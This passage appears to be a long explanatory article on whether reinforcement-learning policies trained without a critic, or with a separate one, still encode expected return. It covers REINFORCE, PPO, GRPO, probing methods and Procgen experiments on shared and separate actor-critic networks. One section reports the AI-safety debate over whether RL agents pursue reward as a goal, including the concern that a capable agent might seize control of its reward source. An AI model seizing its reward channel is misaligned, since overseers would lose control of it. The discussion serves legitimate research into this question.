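# Whether policies that run without a critic still encode expected return

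## What a critic does in training and what remains when it is removed

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The environment may be a video game, a simulated robot or a set of math questions, and the agent is now usually a neural network.

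The policy, also called the actor, is the part of an agent that picks actions. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic makes training less noisy, and engineers normally discard it afterwards. Other methods never train one. In both cases, the deployed network turns observations into actions and has no output for expected reward. It may still compute such an estimate in its activations, the values its internal units take while it processes an observation. Knowing the training method is not enough to determine whether it does, or whether the estimate affects the agent's behaviour.

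### Return, value and advantage

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A return belongs to one particular run, so luck affects it. The value of a state is the average return over all the runs that could follow from it, and the action value is the same average with the first action fixed:

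V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here E stands for the average over the policy's random choices and those of the environment. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. If a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions worth 10 and 8, the state is worth 9 and the advantages are +1 and −1. All these quantities depend on the policy as well as the state, so a chess position that a grandmaster would win can have a low value for a beginner.

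### The REINFORCE update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described the simplest way to train a policy directly. The agent acts, the return comes in, and the algorithm changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a|s)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change in the weights most increases the log-probability of the agent's action. The step makes that action more probable if the return exceeds the baseline b and less probable if it falls short. Williams called algorithms of this form REINFORCE and proved that with a constant learning rate the average step follows the gradient of expected reward.

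The baseline leaves that average unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives a short proof. The average of ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s), which is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying it by any baseline still gives zero. The baseline does reduce noise. Suppose that every return in a task lies between 1,000 and 1,010. Without a baseline, each update pushes strongly to raise the probability of whichever action the agent tried, and the small differences between good and bad actions show only after much averaging.

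In this update, the return only scales the gradient of log π(a|s). Bista calls it a "sampled scalar weight". An action with return 10 and baseline 9 gives a multiplier of 1, as does an action with return 1,010 and baseline 1,009. If the policy and its gradient are otherwise the same, the two updates are identical. No term in the loss compares the return with a prediction made by the policy, so the loss doesn't directly penalize a policy that has no estimate of return or a badly wrong one.

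Training without a critic could still indirectly lead a policy to encode expected return. The update strengthens whatever computation in the network made the rewarded action more probable, and that computation could include an internal estimate of how well things are going.

### PPO and its critic

The baseline is usually the value of the state, V(s). Nobody knows this number exactly, so actor-critic methods train a critic to estimate it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known of these methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

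PPO first runs the current policy for a while and records what happens. At each step it then computes how far events departed from the critic's forecast:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic's estimate is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the critic's next estimate is 6, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 1 + 5.94 − 5 = 1.94. The step went better than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate Âₜ adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights:

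Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. A low λ reduces noise but lets more of the critic's errors into the estimate.

The policy then trains on the recorded data for several passes. For each action, PPO takes the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the agent chose it, and maximizes

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

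With ε = 0.2, the clipping removes any gain from raising the probability of a good action more than 20% above its old level. This guards against the destructively large policy changes that repeated passes over the same data can cause. The critic's own loss is the squared difference between V(sₜ) and a target computed from the observed rewards.

Only the critic's loss compares a prediction with the return. In the policy's loss, the advantage is a fixed number, as the return was in REINFORCE. Programmers have to enforce this with a "stop-gradient" operation, which prevents derivatives from flowing back through the advantage into the critic. Bista lists leaving it out as a common bug, because the policy's loss then also trains the value estimate in unintended ways.

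### GRPO and the group mean

For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the prompt together with the text so far. The critic is typically a model about as large as the policy, so training with one needs much more memory and computation. The reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for the earlier tokens. For these reasons, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the company's later use of GRPO for a much larger model.

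GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and scores each one. The advantage of answer i is its reward relative to the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

When rewards come only at the end of the answer, every token in it receives the same advantage. The rest of the method resembles PPO, including the clipping, with an added penalty if the policy drifts too far from a reference model.

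Suppose each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer earns 0. If seven of eight answers to an easy question are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. If only one of eight answers to a hard question is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no update.

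The group means in this example, 0.875 and 0.125, estimate V for the two questions. GRPO computes these estimates by averaging in the training program, and no network learns to output them. They also don't cover the states partway through an answer. The method suits language models because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), drawing several completions for one prompt is very natural, more so than trying several actions from one state in a robotic task.

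The DeepSeek researchers wrote the updates for supervised fine-tuning, PPO, GRPO and several related methods in a common form, a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of each token's log-probability. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they compute the coefficient. Reward affects a GRPO-trained policy only through that coefficient. Evolution strategies perturb a network's parameters at random and likewise use the return only to weight the perturbations, favouring those that score well.

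### Shared trunks and separate networks

A critic can be a network of its own or an additional output on the policy network. With separate networks, the policy and the critic have no layers in common, and no gradient from the critic's loss reaches the policy's weights. The critic still affects those weights indirectly, because its estimates go into the advantages that scale the policy's updates. With a shared trunk, both use the same early layers and split only near the end. PPO then maximizes a combined objective:

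policy objective − c₁ · (critic's squared error) + c₂ · entropy

The last term rewards randomness in the choice of actions to keep the agent exploring, and the programmer sets the weights c₁ and c₂. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) examined an actor and critic that shared every layer except their output layers, with gradients from both losses flowing into the shared trunk. The trunk therefore learns features that help predict return, and the policy's output layer takes those same features as input.

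Both designs are widely used. Schulman and colleagues kept the networks separate when they compared PPO variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a small policy with two hidden layers of 64 units. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that sharing is common when the agent sees images, because features learned for one objective can help the other. However, the two objectives may require conflicting changes to the shared trunk. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that separate networks can end up holding different information.

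Some designs fall in between. In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues trained a policy and a critic as two networks but gave the policy network an extra value output. Their algorithm periodically pauses policy training and trains the policy network to predict returns through this output, while a penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were. The extra output serves only to shape the policy's features. They also tested a single network in which they blocked the critic's gradient from the shared layers during policy training and let it through while policy training was paused. The number of networks is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy was trained to predict value, which depends on which losses sent gradients into its weights.

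### What remains at deployment

A deployed policy computes action probabilities from an observation and its own weights, without using the critic's output. The critic supplied advantage estimates for the training updates, and these estimates are no longer needed once the updates stop. The essay *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* makes a similar point that agents with a training cut-off only select actions after deployment, whereas an agent that continues to learn selects actions and learns at the same time.

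Some RL systems still need their value estimates after training. A Q-learning agent computes a value for each available action and takes the action with the highest value, so the value estimates define its policy. Game programs such as AlphaZero search through possible continuations while they play and use a value network to evaluate the positions they reach. Removing the value estimates from either kind of system would change how it acts or stop it from acting.

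The architecture also affects what is lost when the critic is removed. If the critic is a separate network, discarding it removes everything its loss trained. If it shares a trunk with the policy, discarding its value output may remove only one layer, often a single weighted sum of the trunk's features. Those features stay in the policy, and a new output trained on them could recover much of the old value estimate. The interesting cases are therefore policies whose weights never received gradients from a critic's loss.

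### What action probabilities reveal about value

One might suppose that a good policy must contain the values of its actions, since it ranks them correctly. For one class of policies it is possible to work out exactly how much the outputs reveal. In entropy-regularized RL the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and a temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. The best possible policy, called soft-optimal, then chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The value of the state, which now includes the bonus, has the following form in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), written here as a sum for a finite set of actions:

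V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

Consider two states with two actions each and a temperature of 1.

| | Q of first action | Q of second action | Probability of first | Probability of second | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 10.13 |
| State 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.13 |

In both states the second action is worth 2 less than the first, so its relative weight is exp(−2), or 0.135, and the first action has probability 1/1.135 = 0.88. The soft value is the higher action value plus log 1.135, which is 0.13. Someone who knows only the probabilities and the temperature τ can recover the difference of 2, because it equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, but cannot tell whether the state is worth 10.13 or 1.13.

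Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, state the general result: in this setting policy gradient methods solve for the optimal action values "up to an additive constant". The constant can differ from state to state, and it is what separates a promising situation from a hopeless one. (Their definition of V averages over a reference policy. With an even reference policy both values in the example fall by log 2, to 9.43 and 0.43, and the gap between them remains 9.)

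Relative action values can be reliably read from a policy's probabilities only if the policy is soft-optimal. A policy that maximizes plain return can put all its probability on the best action, which doesn't show how much better that action is than the others. If training stopped early, the probabilities also depend on the learning rate, the clipping and which actions the policy happened to try, so action values inferred from them can be misleading.

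The argument also concerns only the outputs and leaves open what the hidden layers contain. Garcin and colleagues address the hidden layers with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Accepting a defective part ends the episode early. The value of a state under the best policy depends on how many parts are still to come, but the right decision depends only on the part under inspection. The most compact representation that supports perfect decisions therefore has two codes, "accept" and "reject", and contains no further information about value. A representation with one code for each possible value would predict returns perfectly but would not contain enough information to choose correctly. At least in this task, then, an optimal policy does not need an estimate of V. However, real networks have far more capacity than the minimum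 and may retain a lot of information they do not need.

### Five ways return can become decodable

A quantity is decodable if a simple model can predict it from a network's activations. Expected return can become decodable from a policy's activations in at least five ways, and several may operate at once.

- It is already in the input. A game screen may show the score or the time remaining, and a robot's sensors may give its distance from the target. Activations that merely pass such facts along will predict return.
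- Critic gradients pass through a shared trunk. The training then builds return-predicting features into layers that the policy reads. The extra value output of Cobbe and colleagues has the same effect in a policy network that is nominally separate.
- The policy inherits it from pretraining. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text before RL begins, and it may already represent whether a solution looks correct. DeepSeek's RL run began from a model with mathematical training of this kind.
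- The critic influences which states the agent visits. Even a separate critic affects the policy's updates through the advantage estimates, and so affects the data that the agent collects. Garcin and colleagues found that this can lead an agent to observations that contain more information about return, without its policy network becoming any better at extracting that information.
- The policy computes it in order to choose. An agent that compares possible courses of action may need an estimate of where each one leads.

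The last of these would tell us the most about the policy itself, but successful decoding alone cannot identify it. Training with separate networks, or without a critic, rules out a shared trunk as the source. Testing the model before RL shows what it already encoded. Predicting return from the raw observations shows how much of the result the input alone can explain, and repeating that test on agents trained with different critics shows whether the critic changed the data.

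### Probes, interventions and four claims

The standard tool for decoding is a probe, a small model that researchers fit after training while the network's weights stay fixed. To fit a linear probe, they run the policy for many episodes, record the activations h at each step and the return that followed, and choose weights w and a constant c that bring w·h + c as close as possible to the return. They then test the probe on new episodes, often reporting R², the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. Each episode must go entirely into the fitting set or the test set, because neighbouring steps have nearly the same return and splitting steps at random would let the probe score well by memorizing episodes. Even a perfect estimate of V would not reach an R² of 1 in an environment with randomness, since individual returns vary around their average.

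The weakest claim that such an experiment can support is that return is decodable. Taken alone this means little, for the reasons just given.

A stronger claim is that return can be decoded better from the trained network than from an input control. To test this, researchers fit the same probe to the raw observations, to random features computed from them, or to an untrained copy of the network, and check that the trained network does better. The untrained copy matters because a wide layer of random units already makes many quantities easier to read. For a network with memory, a fair control also includes earlier observations. By the data processing inequality, a network cannot contain more information about return than the observations it has received, and Garcin and colleagues rely on this when they calculate what fraction of the available information a network extracts. A linear probe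 can still do better on the activations than on the pixels because the network has rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can read, so beating the control is evidence that the network has processed the information.

Neither result establishes that the network uses the estimate. To test that, researchers have to change the activations while the policy is running and observe the actions. One method adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to the activations to raise or lower the encoded return. Another removes the component along w, and a third copies in activations from a different state. The estimate counts as used if the actions change as the altered value predicts. Almost any large disturbance will alter what a network does, so a change alone is not enough. Moving the activations equally far in random directions provides a comparison.

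The two-state example shows why the prediction has to be specific. Suppose a researcher could edit the action values inside a soft-optimal policy. In the first state, raising the second action's value from 8 to 10 would change the probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.50 each. Raising both values by 2 would leave the probabilities unchanged, although the value of the state would rise by 2. So if an experiment raises an encoded V and finds no effect on the choice of action, that may be what the theory predicts. V on its own should matter for decisions that depend on how well things are going overall, such as whether to give up on an attempt and start again.

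The strongest claim is that the agent pursues return as a goal. A network could use a value estimate as one signal among many without pursuing return. Showing that an agent pursues return requires situations where the behavior that earns high reward differs from the intended task, and evidence of which one the agent chooses.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

This last claim has long been disputed in AI safety. If RL reliably produced agents that wanted reward for its own sake, a capable agent might try to seize control of whatever issues the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against expecting RL to produce such agents in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner's example is a robot that receives reward for putting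 away trash. The computations active when the reward arrives concern trash and how to grip it, so training strengthens those. Training could reinforce a desire for the reward itself only if that desire were already influencing the robot's decisions.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that obtain high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. Turner has since conceded that language models already know about reward from pretraining, so thoughts about it could be present early in RL, and training might reinforce them.

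Gwern argued in reply that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments showing when this is true. The disagreement stems from a more general expectation that a capable policy needs some form of internal evaluation. An agent in an unfamiliar situation has no rewarded habit to fall back on, so choosing well seems to require judging which outcome would be better.

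Measurements on policies without critics bear directly on this expectation. If such policies regularly contained value estimates and acted on them, internal evaluation would look like something RL tends to produce even when no loss trains it. Turner's conclusion could still hold, because the essay defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices, as an agent that reliably takes reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. Conversely, a trash-collecting robot may act on an accurate estimate of future return that is, in effect, an estimate of how much trash it will put away. As long as reward comes only from putting away trash, the two estimates agree on every state, and no probe can distinguish them.

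## Procgen agents with shared and with separate networks

To test whether a policy's value information comes from the critic's gradients, one can train the same agent with a shared trunk and with separate networks, then compare what the two policies encode. Garcin and colleagues did this on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games. A program generates each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the background and the enemies' starting positions. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. It trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps and is then tested on new levels, so a policy that has only memorized the training levels does badly.

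They used PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), each with and without a shared trunk. PPG, from Cobbe and colleagues, periodically pauses policy training to train the policy network to predict returns. DCPG, from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, normally has a single network. While the policy trains, a penalty keeps the value output close to its old predictions, and the critic is trained later on a larger store of data. PPG and DCPG both send value gradients into the policy's features even when the networks are separate. Only PPO with separate networks keeps those gradients out, so its results matter most here.

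### Four measures of what the features contain

The early layers of each network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, which the output layer takes as input. Garcin and colleagues measured how much information these features carry about four things. They used mutual information, written I(X;Y), the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If 200 levels are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one is on the screen is log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. If the features narrow the choice to 50 equally likely levels, 5.6 bits remain, so the features carry 2 bits about the level.

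With Z for the features at one step and Z′ for those at the next, the four measures are:

- Level identity, I(Z;L): how much the features reveal about which training level the agent is in.
- Value, I(Z;V): how much they reveal about the discounted return that the agent went on to collect in that episode.
- Action, I((Z,Z′);A): how much the features before and after a step reveal about the action taken between them.
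- Consecutive states, I(Z;Z′): how much the features at one step reveal about the features at the next.

The first measure also limits how far a policy can overfit. Garcin and colleagues prove that the average return on the training levels exceeds the average over all levels by at most √(2D² · I(Z;L) / |L|), where |L| is the number of training levels and D/2 is the largest magnitude any state's value can have. With 200 levels, values between −10 and 10, and features that carry 2 bits about the level (1.39 in natural-log units), the gap is at most 2.4 points, and there is no gap if the actor's features carry no information about the level.

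Calculating these quantities exactly would require the full probability distribution of the features, which is unknown. Garcin and colleagues instead estimated them from 4,096 steps of play by the trained agent, using distances between nearest neighbours. For value, the method treats each step as a point with two parts, its features and its return. It finds the distance to the point's third-nearest neighbour using both parts, then counts how many other points lie within that distance on the features alone and on the return alone. If the two parts are unrelated, many points are close on one but far away on the other, which raises the counts. A strong relationship keeps the counts low, which gives a high estimate. The results changed little when the researchers varied the number of neighbours or the distance measure.

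### What an actor and a critic each need

The assembly-line example gives a reason to expect different features in the two networks. Suppose a correct decision about a part earns 1 and a mistake earns 0, with no discounting. An agent that makes no mistakes earns 1 for every remaining part, so the value of a state is the number of parts left. The critic encodes this number, while the actor encodes "accept" or "reject".

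| Part under inspection | Parts left | Actor's code | Critic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | accept | 5 |
| Defective | 5 | reject | 5 |
| Good | 2 | accept | 2 |
| Defective | 2 | reject | 2 |

Only the critic's code contains the value. The critic's code is also predictable over time, because 5 is always followed by 4, whereas we can't predict the next part from the actor's code if defects occur at random. We can infer which action the agent took from a pair of actor codes, but not from the critic's step from 5 to 4, which is the same after a correct "accept" and a correct "reject". If only one training level has six parts, the critic's code 6 identifies that level. The actor's code contains much less information about the level, although a long run of "reject" would suggest one with many defects.

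The actor and the critic each need information that the other's code leaves out. An agent with only the critic's code cannot tell whether the current part is defective. If at least half of all parts are defective, the best it can do is reject every part, which keeps the episode from ending early. Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared trunk generally cannot hold the best representation for both networks.

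### What changed when PPO's networks were separate

Compared with the shared trunk, the features of the separate PPO networks changed as follows across the Procgen games.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Action | +23% | −48% |
| Consecutive states | −96% | +324% |

Seven of the eight changes were consistent with each network specializing in its own task. The critic's features became much more predictable from one step to the next and more specific to the level. The actor lost nearly all information linking consecutive states and became better at distinguishing actions. Separate PPO also scored higher than shared PPO on both training and test levels. It beat a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the extra size of two networks does not alone explain the improvement.

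The exception is the actor's value information, which the ideal actor on the assembly line discards. The separate PPO actor's features carried 37% more information about the return than the shared trunk's, even though no value gradient reached the actor and the critic's loss had directly trained the trunk to predict the return. This increase was almost as large as the critic's.

### Why the separate actor carried more value information

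The advantage estimate is the only remaining connection between the two networks. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways it could carry value information between them.

The first hypothesis, biased data collection, is that the critic affects which states the policy learns to visit, and that images from those states contain more information about the return. For example, an image showing the goal is more informative than one of an empty corridor. The actor's features would then contain more value information because their input does, even if the actor is no better at extracting it. The second hypothesis, implicit knowledge transfer, is that training on the advantages leads the actor to extract the same information as the critic.

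To tell these apart, they calculated the share of the available information that the actor's features retain, which they call compression efficiency:

C(Z;V) = I(Z;V) / I(O;V)

Biased data collection should raise I(O;V), where O is the observed image, and leave the efficiency unchanged, while knowledge transfer should raise the efficiency. The efficiency was 89.3% with a shared trunk and 90.1% with separate networks, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so there was no detectable change. Since the actor's value information grew by 37% at nearly constant efficiency, the images must contain about 36% more of it. Better extraction could not have produced most of the increase, because even perfect extraction would add only 12% starting from 89.3%.

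Part of the change in the images may come from differences in training schedule or skill. Shared PPO made three passes over each batch of data for both policy and critic, whereas separate PPO made one pass for the policy and nine for the critic. The separate agent also played better, and better players reach different states.

A cleaner test changed only the critic's objective. Garcin and colleagues added the MICo loss, which arranges the separate critic's features so that the distance between two states reflects the difference in their values. In most cases, the images the agent then collected carried more information about value. When they instead trained the critic to predict the game's dynamics, pairs of consecutive images carried more information about the actions. The amount of information about the level barely changed, as one would expect, because the policy cannot choose which level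 it plays.

With MICo on the critic, the actor's efficiency for value was 93.9%, not significantly above the original 90.1%, but its efficiency for level identity rose significantly, from 52.3% to 60.4%. So the evidence favours biased data collection as the explanation for value, but the critic may also affect which other information the actor picks out. There is also some uncertainty in the estimates, because the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in images and the researchers had to cap the efficiency at 100%. A modest transfer effect would be hard to see with values this close to the cap.

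Other experiments confirm that a critic can strongly influence a policy even when the two share no layers. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over 100 generated terrains, with separate actor and critic networks. An ordinary critic has to give one estimate for situations that look alike but lead to different returns on different terrains, so they gave the critic, but not the actor, the identity of the terrain. Average return on unseen terrains rose from 90.7 to 155.6 with one critic design and to 190.4 with another.

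They explain the effect with two environments, one easy and one hard. In the easy environment, the better of two actions earns 1 and the worse earns 0.9. In the hard one, they earn 0.2 and 0. A critic that cannot distinguish the environments settles near 0.6, the average for a policy that usually picks the better action. The resulting advantages make the worse action more likely in the easy environment (0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3) and the better action less likely in the hard one (0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4). *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) links the critic to data collection more directly. Agents with small actors performed worse, and the analysis suggests that one of the main reasons is poor data collection caused by critics that underestimate value.

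Garcin and colleagues report that the bias in data collection generally worsened performance. Adding MICo to the PPO critic lowered scores, while training the actor to predict advantages made no noticeable difference. Doing both together improved performance sharply, and the value information in the images fell.

### The dispute over teaching value to the policy

Before these measurements, Cobbe and colleagues had trained the policy's features to predict value on Procgen and argued for doing so. Another group then used Procgen to argue that this would make the policy overfit.

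Cobbe and colleagues observed that PPO did far worse on Procgen with fully separate networks than with a shared trunk. The policy network seemed to need value training to learn to interpret images, so they designed PPG to provide it while reducing the conflict between the policy and value losses. PPG trains the policy for 32 rounds without interference from the value loss and stores the data. It then makes six passes over all the stored data to train the policy network's extra value output, with the penalty that preserves the action probabilities.

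PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. The extra training phase could have helped by improving the policy's features or by making the separate critic more accurate. To see which mattered more, Cobbe and colleagues moved the critic's additional training out of this phase and into ordinary policy training. Performance dropped only slightly, and they concluded that on Procgen the features matter more. The single-network version of PPG did almost as well as the version with two. *DNA* (2022) took a similar approach, with separate networks and a third training phase that transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy under a constraint.

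Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a policy that has to handle new levels should not be trained to predict value. Their example is a pair of levels from the game Ninja whose opening scenes are equivalent apart from their colours. The correct move in both is to go right, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. Reaching the goal earns 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening scenes are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. Nothing in the visible layout explains the difference. A network can predict it only by learning, for example, that black backgrounds belong to short levels, and a policy that uses such features may fail when the backgrounds change.

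"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" proposed training the policy network to predict the advantage instead of the value. A separate critic still estimates value, but its gradients don't update the policy network. The advantage compares actions within one state, so it should depend less on how much of the level remains. The full method, IDAAC, adds a third network that takes the policy's features at two moments from an episode and predicts which came first. The policy network is trained to make this order unpredictable from its features, which pushes out information about the time remaining.

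On unseen levels, IDAAC scored 163.7 and PPG scored 152.2, with PPO's score set to 100. On the training levels, PPG led 144.5 to 132.2. This fits the idea that value features help a policy on familiar levels and hurt it on new ones. The most direct test was a version that predicted value instead of advantage and was otherwise the same. It did worse on unseen levels in the four games where it was tested.

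Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger value-prediction errors generalized better. This is weaker evidence, because training on more levels improves generalization and also makes values harder to memorize. Prediction error and generalization would therefore rise together even if value features did no harm.

The ranking of the two methods also did not hold up in later work. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reran the comparison with the same settings for every game, whereas Raileanu and Fergus had tuned theirs for each game. On unseen levels, their method without the guessing network scored 136.7, PPG scored 160.3 and DCPG scored 184.5. DCPG trains its policy features on value more directly than PPG does, through a shared trunk. Whatever problems value features have, they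 can still support some of the best generalization on this benchmark.

### Batch size and the variety of the data

Both sides can be right if value information comes in two kinds. Some of it holds in every level: in Ninja, a goal close by with a clear path to it means a high return. Some holds only in particular levels, such as the link between a black background and a short level. Garcin and colleagues separate the two with an identity from information theory:

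I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V)]

The first term is the value information that remains useful once the level is known. The bracketed expression is the part tied to the level's identity, and increasing it tends to increase overfitting. A value loss rewards both kinds equally. Which kind the network learns may depend on the data in each update.

An ordinary PPO update in these experiments used 16,384 images. PPG's value training used the data from 32 such rounds, about 524,000 images, which covered many more episodes and stages of play. Such variety makes memorizing individual backgrounds less effective and favors features that work across levels. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) tested PPG's design choices on all 16 games and found that the variety of the data and the strength of the penalty that preserves the policy both mattered. With varied data and a suitable penalty, the policy could train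 on value frequently, and with fewer passes over the data, without losing performance.

Garcin and colleagues repeated the experiment on data variety while measuring the policy's features. Most of the increase in level information came from the additional gradient updates. Value information and game scores increased only when the value training used large, varied batches. They conclude that PPG and DCPG benefit from the value information that is common to all levels. This is an inference, because they measured total value information and total level information, not the two terms of the identity. The conclusion also fits their other results. Data augmentation, which alters the images to make the data more varied, improved the scores of all three algorithms. Training the actor to predict the game's dynamics helped PPG and DCPG, which use large batches for this training, but not PPO. They hypothesize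 that what a policy learns to predict matters less than whether the prediction carries over to new levels.

The DCPG experiments show the memorization more directly. The researchers took pairs of states and compared the weight changes that would correct the critic's prediction for each state. When the two changes point in similar directions, learning about one state helps with the other. In PPG's critic, the changes agreed less as the number of training levels rose, which suggests that the critic was memorizing states one by one. They agreed more in DCPG's critic, which trains later and on more data. The researchers also built a version of DCPG in which a second, separate critic supplied the advantages and the delayed value output only trained the policy's features. This version still outperformed PPG on the unseen levels of the four games they plotted, so the delayed training seems to have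 produced better features, not just better advantages.

Level information in the policy evidently doesn't always hurt performance. The separate PPG actor retained 75.5% of the available information about the level, compared with 52.3% for the separate PPO actor, yet PPG performed better. But when Liu and colleagues gave the terrain's identity to the walking robot's actor as well as its critic, returns collapsed in both training and testing. An explicit label may be easier to misuse than the traces of a level that remain in ordinary features.

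Cobbe and colleagues found that separate networks greatly worsen PPO's performance on Procgen, but Garcin and colleagues found that they improve it. The number of passes over the data is a likelier cause of this conflict than the variety of the data, though neither group tested this explanation. Cobbe and colleagues found in PPG that one pass is about right for a policy and that the critic benefits from many more, and the PPO with separate networks that Garcin and colleagues used followed that pattern. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, found that PPO with separate networks collapsed on Atari games under the usual settings, with eight copies of the game running in parallel, and recovered when they doubled the number of copies. More varied data may explain that recovery, but variety cannot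 explain the conflict on Procgen, because Cobbe and colleagues, who got the worse result, ran 256 games in parallel and Garcin and colleagues only 64.

### What a shared trunk implies

In standard Procgen agents, the discarded value output is a linear layer, so a linear probe has the same form. If the critic's gradients reach a shared trunk, the probe is therefore almost certain to decode value from it. The probe should do about as well as the critic did, at least on the kind of states the critic trained on, so its success is little evidence about the policy.

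The policy also may not use the value estimate, even though its output layer receives the shared features. Suppose one feature tracks value and the output layer adds twice its amount to every action's score. Action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the feature has no effect on behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related risk in training, which is that the shared features can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy when the critic's loss dominates.

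An architecture diagram can also be misleading about whether the critic's gradients reach the policy. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), the critic reads the output of the policy's recurrent encoder, a network with memory that summarizes past observations. A stop-gradient prevents the critic's loss from changing that encoder, so only the policy's objective trains it. The critic resembles a probe fitted during training, except that it also receives the simulator's true state. Networks with this design count as separate when explaining where the policy's value information came from, even though they overlap.

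Separate networks do not imply that value information is absent or even reduced. The separate PPO actor retained about 90% of the return information in its images, close to the critic's 94%. It had no value loss, but its images contained a lot of information about the return, and training put no pressure on it to discard that information. Its critic also still affected which images it saw. It is therefore essential to compare a policy with the raw observations when it has separate networks, as when it is trained without a critic. Here the comparison showed that the 37% increase came mostly from the input.

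Mutual information also captures relationships that a linear probe can miss. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the return is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. Together they determine the return completely, but the best weighted sum of the two can only predict 0.5 every time, for an R² of zero. The nearest-neighbour estimate would still detect the relationship. Some of the value information in the separate actor could likewise be in a form that a single output layer cannot read. Linear probes on Pong agents with separate networks test linear decodability more directly.

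The Procgen results also contain some indirect evidence about whether policies use value information. Adding MICo to the actor usually increased its value information and lowered its scores. Training the actor to predict dynamics generally reduced its value information, and PPG and DCPG improved. One might expect the opposite if policies relied heavily on value information. These losses also changed other features, so the comparison does not show that value is useless to a policy. Garcin and colleagues measured the features of trained agents without altering them during play, so the measurements cannot show whether or how often an actor uses its estimate of the return.

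## Shared trunks in practice: OpenAI Five and CoinRun

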